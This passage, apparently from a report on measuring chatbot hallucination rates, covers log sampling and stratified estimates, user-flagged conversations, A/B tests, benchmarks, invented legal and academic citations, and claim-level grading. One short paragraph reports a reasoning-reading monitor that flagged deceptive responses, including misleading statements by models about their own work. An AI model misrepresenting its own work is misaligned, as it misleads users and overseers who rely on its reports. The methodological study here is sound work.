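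The forecast could use a much smaller sample than OpenAI's study did, because factual errors are far more common than most of the behaviors the study covered. The simulation's inaccuracy is a bigger problem than sample size. On OpenAI's factuality test, the share of responses with a major error changed by a factor of about 1.2 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and about 1.5 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. A method whose typical error is a factor of 1.5 could easily miss changes of this size. Its forecasts would need to be more accurate than assuming the new model has the old model's error rate, with the same grader measuring both models. Because the same grader would produce both the forecast and the measured outcome, the two could agree closely even if the grader missed half the errors.

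No developer appears to have published such a forecast for ordinary factual errors and then checked it against real use. OpenAI has come closest, with its factuality tests on representative prompts and its forecasts of other behaviors for GPT-5.4. But the hallucination section of its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra covers only conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, October 2026) also reports hallucinations under the heading "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users".

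## Sampling real conversations after release

After release, a developer has users' actual conversations, but far too many to check them all. In OpenAI's test on prompts resembling ChatGPT use, a reply from gpt-5-thinking contained seven or eight factual claims on average. At that rate, a million conversations a week would contain at least seven million claims. Someone with access to the logs has to pick a few thousand replies to check, and how they pick them determines what the result can show.

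### Uniform random samples

In a uniform random sample, every reply in the log has the same chance of selection. The share of sampled replies with an error is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole log, and the evaluator doesn't need to know beforehand which subjects produce errors. The drawback is that most of the replies checked are correct. If 2.8% of replies contain an error, checking 2,000 finds about 56 of them. A kind of error that occurs in one reply in 10,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample.

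The evaluator has to choose between sampling replies and sampling conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sampled user messages at random, so a conversation with 20 messages was 20 times as likely to be in the sample as one with a single message. This method is right for estimating the share of replies with an error. To estimate the share of conversations with an error, an evaluator would sample whole conversations and check every reply in them.

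Many replies, such as poems and greetings, contain no factual claims. If 40% of replies contain factual claims and 7% of those replies have an error, the error rate is 7% of replies with factual claims, or 2.8% of all replies. Anyone who publishes an error rate needs to state which replies it covers.

The sample should also cover several weeks. In OpenAI's data on prohibited content and misleading behavior, rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. To measure GPT-5.4, the researchers waited seven days after release and then sampled two full weeks.

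### Sampling risky requests more heavily

Hallucination rates differ greatly between subjects. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) sorted real dialogues into 21 topics by their opening question. The rate was 60% for mathematics, 36% for medical questions, 17% for professional emails and 0% for three topics, one of which combined philosophy, definitions and legal concepts. The groups were probably small, since a rate such as 42.11% matches 8 errors in 19 dialogues. If a group had only 20 dialogues, a true rate of about 14% could still produce no errors. But the differences are large enough to justify checking some subjects more closely than others.

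A stratified sample does this by dividing the log into groups, called strata, and sampling each separately. Suppose that 5% of a million weekly conversations ask for references or case law. An evaluator checks 1,000 conversations from that group and 1,000 from the rest, and finds errors in 180 and 20. Adding these up gives 200 errors in 2,000 conversations, or 10%, which is far too high because half the sample came from a group that makes up a twentieth of the traffic. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate *p* by its share of the traffic, *w*:

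*w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.05 × 18% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.8%

The 95% confidence interval is this estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √[ *w*<sub>1</sub>²*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>²*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub> ]

*n* is the number of conversations checked in each group, and *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is the variance of that group's measured rate. Multiplying a rate by *w* multiplies its variance by *w*², and the variances of two independent samples add. In the example, the terms under the root are 0.00000037 and 0.00001769. The root of their sum is 0.00425, which gives a margin of 0.83 percentage points and an interval from about 2.0% to 3.6%. The interval covers only sampling error and assumes the checker made no mistakes.

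The estimate implies about 28,000 conversations with errors each week. About 9,000 of them are requests for references, which make up 5% of the traffic but about a third of the errors.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the second term, because each error found among the other conversations represents 950 in the log, compared with 50 for each error found among the reference requests. The table compares three ways to allocate 2,000 checks if the true rates are 18% and 2%.

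| Reference requests checked | Other conversations checked | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for reference requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 (uniform sample) | About 1,900 | ±0.72 points | ±7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.83 points | ±2.4 points |
| 250 | 1,750 | ±0.67 points | ±4.8 points |

The equal split is therefore slightly worse than a uniform sample for the overall rate, although it is three times as precise for reference requests. The best split for the overall rate makes each group's sample proportional to *w*√[*p*(1 − *p*)], and the last row is close to it. The gain over a uniform sample is small, so the main reason to stratify here is to learn about the risky group.

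Stratifying requires sorting the whole log, usually with an automated classifier. The classifier's mistakes don't bias the overall estimate as long as it puts every conversation in exactly one group and the weights are the actual sizes of those groups. If it misses a request for case law, that conversation is counted with the rest. Taking the weights from another source is riskier because they may not match the log. If the case-law group's real share were 8% instead of 5%, the overall rate would be 3.3%.

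Sampling risky conversations more heavily may be the only practical way to find very rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests it for failures that occur once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of a million would probably miss. This approach only helps if the evaluator can guess where the failures are likely to occur.

### Conversations that users flagged

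The easiest way to find errors is to check the conversations where users have reported them. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and xAI's privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, allows the company to use these ratings for research and to improve its service.

The number of reports depends on users as well as on the model. If users flag 1% of the 28,000 conversations with errors and one in 5,000 of the correct ones, there will be 280 justified flags and 194 mistaken ones. An error will then appear in 59% of flagged conversations, compared with 2.8% of all conversations. If a more prominent button doubled the justified flags but not the mistaken ones, total flags would rise by 59% and the share of flagged conversations with an error would rise to 74%, with no change in the model. Users also report only the errors they notice. They may discover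 that a court case doesn't exist when they try to look it up, but a user who is given the wrong birth date for a minor poet will probably never find out.

For the hallucination test in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, removed identifying details, and had Astra reply. It measured how often the reply contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Both measures are useful because a model can, for example, correct the year of a treaty but name the wrong signatory. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, especially at settings that allow very little time or reasoning. OpenAI warns against treating these error rates as production error rates.

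Such a set is still useful for checking whether known errors have gone away, and for comparing models on difficult requests without checking thousands of easy ones. It also supplies real examples for people who study why models fail. But it tends to favor a new model over the model whose errors it contains. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but different ones. On a set made up of the older model's errors, the newer model will look much better, although neither is more accurate overall.

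Chance adds to this effect. If a model gives the wrong year in 30% of its replies to a question, a user may flag one of those replies, yet the same model would get the question right 70% of the time on a second try. An evaluator should therefore have the old model answer again too, instead of assuming it would repeat every error. This removes the effect of chance but not that of errors the old model makes consistently. The Astra card attributes the flagged conversations to "prior models" without breaking them down by model, which makes it hard to judge how much this affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticize the card more generally for not always explaining its evaluations properly.

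OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (May 2026) makes similar claims. Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. The announcement gives no absolute rates, so the 37.3% reduction could mean a fall from about 40% to 25% or from about 4% to 2.5%. Neither reduction shows how much the model improved on ordinary requests.

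It is also unclear from the wording whether OpenAI counted false claims or calculated their share of all claims. This matters because the same announcement describes the new model's answers as tighter. If the answers contained 20% fewer claims, the number of false claims would fall by 20% even if each claim were as likely to be wrong as before. The May figures also cannot be combined with the Astra results to track progress over the summer, because they compare different models, and one counts claims while the other counts responses.

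### Comparing two versions on live traffic

In an A/B test, a developer gives a new version to a random group of users while the rest keep the old one, then checks a uniform sample of replies from each group to see whether the new version makes fewer errors. Both groups use the service in the same weeks and start with the same sorts of request, so a difference in error rates beyond sampling error must come from the new version, including any change it causes in what people ask. Comparing last month's replies with this month's would mix the effect of the model with the week-to-week variation in OpenAI's data.

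Small improvements require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

replies from each version. For a fall from 2.8% to 2.1%, that is about 7,600 replies from each. The test also exposes some users to a version that may turn out to be worse.

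OpenAI used this design, with a random sample of responses, to measure the reduction in flattery from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A developer could measure hallucination the same way by having a fact-checking grader assess the replies.

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a different kind of live comparison. From November 1 to 14, 2025, the company gave early versions of the model to a growing share of users without announcing it, and ran blind comparisons with the previous model. Grok 4.1 won 64.78% of them. This measures preference, which is not the same as accuracy, since a judge who doesn't know the facts may prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know". A growing share would also complicate a comparison of error rates. If 10% of users had the new model in the first week and 50% in the second, most of its replies would come from the second week and most of the old model's from the first.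 The evaluator would need to compare the two models within each day or week.

### What the logs leave out

Even a perfect random sample represents only the conversations that the evaluator is allowed to use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI excluded conversations from its own employees, business accounts and users who had opted out. It also excluded Temporary Chats, the coding tool Codex, direct requests from programs and conversations with attachments. The researchers say their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

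Checking more of the usable logs does not correct for the missing conversations. If the usable logs cover 70% of conversations and have an error rate of 2.8%, and the other 30% have an error rate of 6%, the overall rate is 3.8%. The rates probably do differ, because the missing conversations include those with attachments and those that often run without web search.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can check for hallucinations in its own users' conversations. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of a British government assistant, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. The service measured accuracy, speed, safety and trust. Results like these apply only to one product, with its own instructions and documents, but that is usually what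 its operator needs to know.

Random sampling includes errors that users never noticed, which is its main advantage over reviewing flagged conversations. The evaluator still has to recognize those errors, and the log may not contain enough information to do so. If a model tells a user that their lease allows pets, and the log doesn't include the lease, the evaluator can't determine whether the claim is true by searching.

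### Privacy and repeated users

Privacy rules can limit which conversations evaluators may use and how they check them. In the study described in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, researchers used automated tools to sort user messages and read none themselves. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, software removed personal information, models classified the messages, and researchers ran approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups.

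These safeguards work well for counting topics but less well for checking facts. If software has replaced a name with a blank, nobody can check the birthday that the model gave for that person. Obscure people are among the subjects that models get wrong most often, so leaving out such claims could make the error rate look too low. An evaluator should at least report how many claims it could not check. If no person may read the conversations, the developer needs a separate set, from users who have agreed to human review, to compare the automated grader's verdicts with human ones. A grader that searches the web may also send private details to a search engine unless the developer filters its queries.

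De-identification should preserve some way to tell which conversations came from the same person, such as a random code. Someone who asks about the same obscure subject every day may get the same error every day, so an evaluator learns less from ten conversations with that person than from ten with different people. If each user in the sample contributes *m* conversations, the variance of the estimated error rate is larger by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors in two conversations with the same user. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. A sample of 2,000 conversations then gives about as much information as 1,100 from different people, and the confidence interval is a third wider.

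In a uniform sample of 2,000 conversations from a service with hundreds of thousands of users, few people will appear twice, so the correction hardly matters. It matters more in a small pilot, or in a stratum such as case law, where a handful of lawyers may account for much of the traffic. To estimate the share of conversations with errors, it is better to keep the repeats and calculate the interval by resampling users instead of conversations. Taking only one conversation per user would give a monthly user as much influence on the estimate as an hourly user.

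### Published rates

No developer appears to have published an absolute rate of ordinary factual errors for a random sample of the replies its users received. OpenAI's rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.4 comes from live traffic but leaves out honest mistakes. OpenAI also used a monitor that reads models' reasoning to look for deception in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. These figures also leave out honest mistakes, and they include misleading statements about the model's own work, so they can't be used as a hallucination rate.

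xAI comes closer. It measured the hallucination rate of Grok 4.1, without extended reasoning but with web search, on a stratified sample of real requests for information, and reports a significant reduction from Grok 4 Fast. Both models' rates are for the same kind of request, so xAI probably generated at least some of the replies for the test. The announcement doesn't describe the strata or say whether xAI weighted them by their share of traffic. Without those weights, the rate could be as misleading as the 10% in the example above.

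xAI also averages differently from OpenAI. It calculates the share of false claims in each response, then averages over responses. If one response makes a single claim, which is false, and another makes nine true ones, this method gives 50%, while dividing all the false claims by all the claims gives 10%. Short wrong answers therefore raise xAI's figure more than they would raise OpenAI's.

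## Testing a released model without its conversation logs

Outsiders without access to a developer's logs can put their own questions to a released model, or look for invented material in documents that people have filed or published. Testers who ask their own questions can calculate an error rate because they know how many answers they checked, but they have to guess what other people ask. Errors found in documents come from real use, but they can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many other documents were written with a model's help.

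### Recall without search

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures what a model can recall without search. The original version, which Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system drew the facts from authoritative publications, rewrote or dropped ambiguous questions, and kept those that were hard for leading models. Every question has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

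The testers instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, and add that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades the answers. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and everything else scores zero. The net score is the total as a percentage of the number of questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

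The hallucination rate is a separate figure, the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and revising those that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that each model answers the new version's 3,000 questions once, without tools. The best net score has risen from 4.8 in the original paper to 67, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The new questions don't explain the rise, since models score about two points lower on them on average.

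The table shows results for autumn 2026. The effort level, shown in brackets, controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The figures for the Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Entries marked "about" and all entries in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

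| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 65% to 79% | 59% | 12% to 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% |

The range for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its place in the accuracy ranking, below Fable 5.2 and above every other model. Because the published scores are rounded, Fable's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

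### Why the most accurate model may guess more

Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, but when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Argon does so about one time in 25. A model's knowledge and its tendency to guess are different properties, and developers can change one without the other. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

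Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Fable gets 31 more right than Argon and about 10 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, as in the net score, Fable leads by 67 to 46. If an error loses five points, Argon leads by about 38 to 19. The two are level when an error loses about three points, which is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a confidence target of 75%.

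Two models can also have nearly the same net score but very different hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 42 for Argon on the older questions. Astra got 63% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 51%, while Argon got 50% right and had a rate of 15%.

A model can guess less without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra on the newer questions, at 59% compared with 50%.

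### What else can move the figure

The effort setting alone can greatly change a model's hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. One possible reason is that longer reasoning more often turns up a candidate answer, which the model then gives instead of abstaining. But this pattern may not hold for other models. Fable 5.2 is wrong on 12% or 13% of all questions at each of its three highest settings, and its hallucination rate stays close to 57%, as far as the rounded figures show. Anyone quoting a rate should therefore name both the model and the effort level. People using a chatbot app may not know which level they are getting.

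The results also depend on the questions. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the original questions and 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis does not explain the drop. Mistakes in the answer key could be part of the reason, because they most distort the score of a model that is rarely wrong. On version 1.1, Argon gave only about 60 wrong answers to 3,000 questions. If the key were wrong for 2% of the questions and Argon gave the true answer to all of those, the key alone would produce 60 apparent errors. Sixty extra errors would add little to GPT-6 Astra's several hundred.

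Leaked questions are less of a concern here because the company keeps the scored set private. It has published a separate subset with the same mix of difficulty. Across 86 models in October 2026, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points. The public questions were new at the time, so the small difference shows that the two sets are equally hard. If a later model scores much higher on the public set than on the private one, its developer has probably trained it on the public questions.

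Even a carefully calculated hallucination rate is easy to misread. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes Carbon as hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions, but that figure is the share of wrong answers among only the questions Carbon did not answer correctly. On the rest of those, it abstained or answered only partly. If Carbon got about 58% of all the questions right at that setting, as it does at high effort, it gave a wrong answer to about 1.8% of them. Neither number estimates how often a person using Gemini will get a false answer, because the test uses hard specialist questions and gives the model no access to search.

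The model behind a product can also change faster than anyone can test it. Google released four Gemini models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). When Argon's results came out at the end of September, only selected users had access to the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* that by November 19, Argon had reached the Gemini app and already been replaced there by Gemini 4 Neon. Argon's 4% result therefore applied to the app's main model for a few weeks at most.

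### Long answers with citations

Unlike AA-Omniscience, HalluHard covers long answers, follow-up questions (two for each of its 950 opening questions) and web search. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark, require models to cite a source for each factual claim. Their software then searches for the source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and checks whether it supports the claim.

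A model may cite a court case that doesn't exist, or cite a real case for something the judge never said. A tester can find the first error by searching for the case's title, but has to open the source to find the second. Giving the model web search helps prevent the first error, because the model can copy the details of a source it has just found. It helps less with the second, because the model still has to read the source correctly. Fan and colleagues found that the second error remained common even with search.

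The lowest hallucination rate in the paper was about 30%, from Claude Opus 4.5 with search. Without search, its rate was about twice as high. That model dates from late 2025, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to the models people use now, but the effect of search is still informative.

HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For example, a model might give the correct dose of a drug but cite a guideline that doesn't mention the dose. This standard makes sense for a lawyer or doctor who needs to rely on the citation. It also means some of the claims in the 30% are true, and the rate can't be compared directly with that of AA-Omniscience, which scores only the answer. Most people don't ask a chatbot to give a source for every statement. An outsider who wanted to test more ordinary requests could send the model the opening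 messages from WildChat, the public collection of chats, and check its replies in the same way.

### Journalists' questions about the news

Specialists can test the finished product in a subject they know well. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reports such a test. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages. They collected the answers in May and June 2025 and judged about 3,000 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

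They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This figure made most of the headlines, but it covers much more than hallucination. Major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of the answers. Serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31%. These two figures add up to 51%, so at least 6% of the answers had both. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

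Some of the errors in the 20% involved outdated information. For example, some assistants still named Francis as pope after Leo XIV succeeded him in May 2025. A benchmark written a year earlier would not catch this. The assistants also declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%.

The study's main strength is that the journalists used the same consumer products as the public, with search, in many languages. But they asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, which few people would do. This may have produced more sourcing problems than an ordinary question would, such as claims attributed to a broadcaster that had not reported them. Journalists also have high standards for attribution, and their employers have an interest in how chatbots treat news. A panel of readers might have set a different threshold for a "significant" problem,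 though neither point makes the journalists' judgments wrong.

The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because most of the answers were to the same 30 questions. If all 2,700 answers were independent, the margin of error for a rate of 20% would be about 1.5 percentage points. But each question received about 90 answers, and some questions are harder than others for every assistant, so answers to the same question tend to be correlated. Even a correlation of 0.05 would multiply the variance by 1 + 89 × 0.05, or about 5.5, and widen the margin to 3.5 points. Adding questions would have reduced the margin more than collecting more answers to the same ones. Neither margin accounts for how the broadcasters chose the questions, and news is only a small part of what people ask chatbots about.

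### Questions about public services

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, has a benchmark called CitizenQuery-UK, which contains more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers about matters such as benefits, taxes and immigration. Software generated the pairs from the government's website, gov.uk. The researchers used them to test 11 models, measuring factual accuracy, answer length and how often the models declined to answer.

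Large and small models, both open and proprietary, were competitive with one another. The ODI was more concerned that each model's results varied widely, with a "long tail" of bad answers that an average would hide. A test with 22,000 questions can catch failures too rare to appear in a smaller one.

The models also tended to give long answers and rarely responded with "I don't know". When the researchers made the models give shorter answers, the models sometimes made more errors despite making fewer claims, because they drew on information from elsewhere on the web instead of official guidance. An operator who shortens a chatbot's answers to make them easier to read should therefore test their accuracy again.

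The main weakness of CitizenQuery-UK is that software wrote its questions from pages on gov.uk, so each question has an answer on the page and often uses the page's own terms. Real people leave out details or ask about situations that no page covers. Someone might ask whether they can get help with the rent without mentioning where in the UK they live, although the rules differ between Scotland and England. The right response would be to ask where they live. The British government's pilots of GOV.UK Chat collected 26,000 questions from actual users. Those would be a better guide to what people ask, but someone would still have to work out the correct answers, which CitizenQuery-UK already includes.

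### Invented cases in court filings

Court cases provide some of the clearest evidence that hallucinations cause harm outside tests. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Several people have since kept lists of such incidents, including Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who maintains a widely cited database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

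Voss cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 US cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Such records are convincing evidence of individual incidents because a judge or an opposing lawyer has looked for the cited case and failed to find it, and they also show what the error cost.

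The growth in the count does not show that models were hallucinating more. An incident reaches the list only if a lawyer uses a model for a filing, the model invents a case, the lawyer misses it, someone else notices it, and a court mentions it. A change at any of these steps changes the count. Suppose that in one year lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with AI, 2% of them still contain an invented case when they reach the court, and the court or the other side catches 10% of those, which gives 200 incidents. The next year there are 400,000 such filings, 1% contain an invented case, and 40% of those are caught. That gives 1,600 incidents, eight times as many, even though the share of filings with an invented case has halved.

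All the numbers in this example except the final counts are made up, because nobody knows the real ones. Lawyers rarely have to report that they used AI, and those who find and remove an invented case before filing leave no record of it. Detection probably did improve between 2025 and 2026, since judges and opposing lawyers had heard of the problem and had better tools for checking citations. A ruling may also come months after the filing and often does not name the model, so a count for 2026 partly reflects models that developers have since replaced.

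### Invented references in research papers

Audits of research papers look more like proper measurements, because auditors check every paper in a collection instead of waiting for complaints. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found about 100 invented references in just over 50 of them (1.1%).

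*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked all the papers from three series of language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist. Most of these papers were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in the study. Because the same researchers checked both years, better detection is less likely to explain this rise than the rise in court cases.

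These audits calculate rates by dividing by the number of papers. The 1.1% for NeurIPS is the share of published papers with an invented reference, which is useful to a conference organizer but doesn't show how often a model invents references. If each paper had 40 references, about 100 of 194,000 references were fake, or 0.05%. That isn't the model's error rate either, because authors found most of those references themselves. To calculate that rate, an auditor would need to know how many references a model generated, including those that authors checked and discarded.

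By contrast, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references and knew how many they had received. They could therefore calculate the rate of invented references for each model, but not how many such references get past authors and reviewers. The rate could be low in published papers even if it is high in the models' own output.

Other documents are even harder to count. Voss describes how Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government review after readers found fabricated academic references and an invented quotation. No list of all consultants' reports exists to compare this case with, and many reports are never published.

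### Finding a denominator

An outsider with access to a court's electronic records could check the filings themselves, as auditors did with research papers, instead of relying on the incidents people happened to notice. They could draw 1,000 filings at random and look up every case cited. If ten filings contained an invented case, the estimated share would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Repeating this each year would show whether the problem was growing. Filings from before 2022 could serve as a control, because people also made citation errors before chatbots were available.

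This would still be a rate for filings, and it would reflect the behavior of both models and lawyers. To separate the two, the outsider would need to know which filings involved AI. A court rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use would help, though the lawyers who checked their work least might also be the least likely to disclose it.

Two independent lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many both have missed. If one lists 400 incidents, another lists 300, and 100 are on both, the second list includes a quarter of those on the first. If it also includes a quarter of all incidents, there are 1,200 in total, and 600 are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. For hallucinations, the estimate would probably be too low, because a well-publicized incident is likely to be on both lists and an invented citation that nobody noticed can't be on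 either.

### What outsiders can say about everyday use

The three routes fail in different places, as the table shows.

| | Benchmarks | Specialists' questions | Finished documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers or documents checked | Known | Known | Known for audits, unknown for lists of incidents |
| What the tester examines | A named model, often without search | A consumer product, or models on one subject | Work by people who used various models |
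| Where the questions come from | Chosen to be hard | Chosen or generated for one subject | Real tasks |
| Errors likely to be missing | Those in requests unlike the test | Those outside the subject | Those that users corrected or nobody noticed |
| Best use | Comparing models | Judging a product for one purpose | Showing harm and what it costs |

AA-Omniscience is very useful for choosing a model that must answer questions from memory, while the broadcasters' study is more useful to a newsroom. Outsiders can't use either to calculate a hallucination rate for all conversations, because they don't know how often people make each kind of request or how hard those requests are.

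Outsiders could get closer to the error rate in actual use by combining sources. OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT reports each topic's share of use. An outsider could draw real requests on each topic from WildChat, run them through the current consumer product with search on, check the answers, and weight each topic's error rate by its share of use. The estimate would have the advantage of using real requests, but they would be old, the broad topics would mix easy questions with hard ones, and conversations with attached files would be missing.

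## Deciding which claims are false and correcting for the checker's mistakes

Evaluators have to decide which claims in the answers are false, whether the answers come from a developer's logs or from an outsider's own questions. Checking thousands of long answers by hand is too slow, so most evaluators use a model as a grader, often with web search. Graders make mistakes, and when false claims are rare, those mistakes can distort the measured rate more than sampling error does.

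### Splitting an answer into claims

The usual procedure has four steps. The checker splits the answer into separate claims, drops opinions and anything else that nobody could verify, looks for evidence on each remaining claim, and marks it true, false or undecided. Take this short answer:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. She often cycled to her laboratory on Sundays, and she remains the most inspiring scientist of her time.

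The last clause is an opinion, so the checker drops it. The chemistry prize came in 1911, so that claim is false. Suppose the checker finds no evidence for or against the claim about cycling on Sundays. The checker could split the answer into four claims (her birth, the two prizes and the cycling) or into seven, by separating the place of birth from the year and each prize from its date. The table shows the resulting claim-level rates.

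| | Four claims | Seven claims |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided claim counted as true | 25% | 14% |
| Undecided claim left out | 33% | 17% |
| Undecided claim counted as false | 50% | 29% |

The response-level rate depends less on how the checker splits an answer into claims, because this answer contains a false claim however it is split. The rate still depends on how the checker treats undecided claims, since many answers contain undecided claims but no clearly false ones.

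There is no natural point at which to stop splitting an answer into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains one claim about each state, but also "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". The paper recommends asking instead whether each claim follows from the answer and makes sense on its own. "She won it in 1910" fails the second test because a checker who sees only that sentence doesn't know who won what.

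Evaluators usually have a model split the answer into claims. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model to extract only statements that a fact-checker could in theory verify, and not to judge whether they are true. If the whole answer is a name or a place, the model may use the question to turn it into a full claim.

Models seldom misstate a claim when they split an answer into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the original answer and 13 that made no sense without context. But the list of claims can change from one run to the next. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore, a widely used checker, twice on the same answers, and it produced the same list less than half the time. *DecMetrics* (2025)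 warns of a rarer problem, in which the splitting step changes a claim and the checker then verifies something the answer didn't say.

True statements that don't answer the question can also make a model look more accurate. Amatya and colleagues asked a model they had trained for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The reply earned a factuality score of 0.93 out of 1. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims from long answers, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and by 11 to 15 for other factual requests.

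### From FActScore to graders with web search

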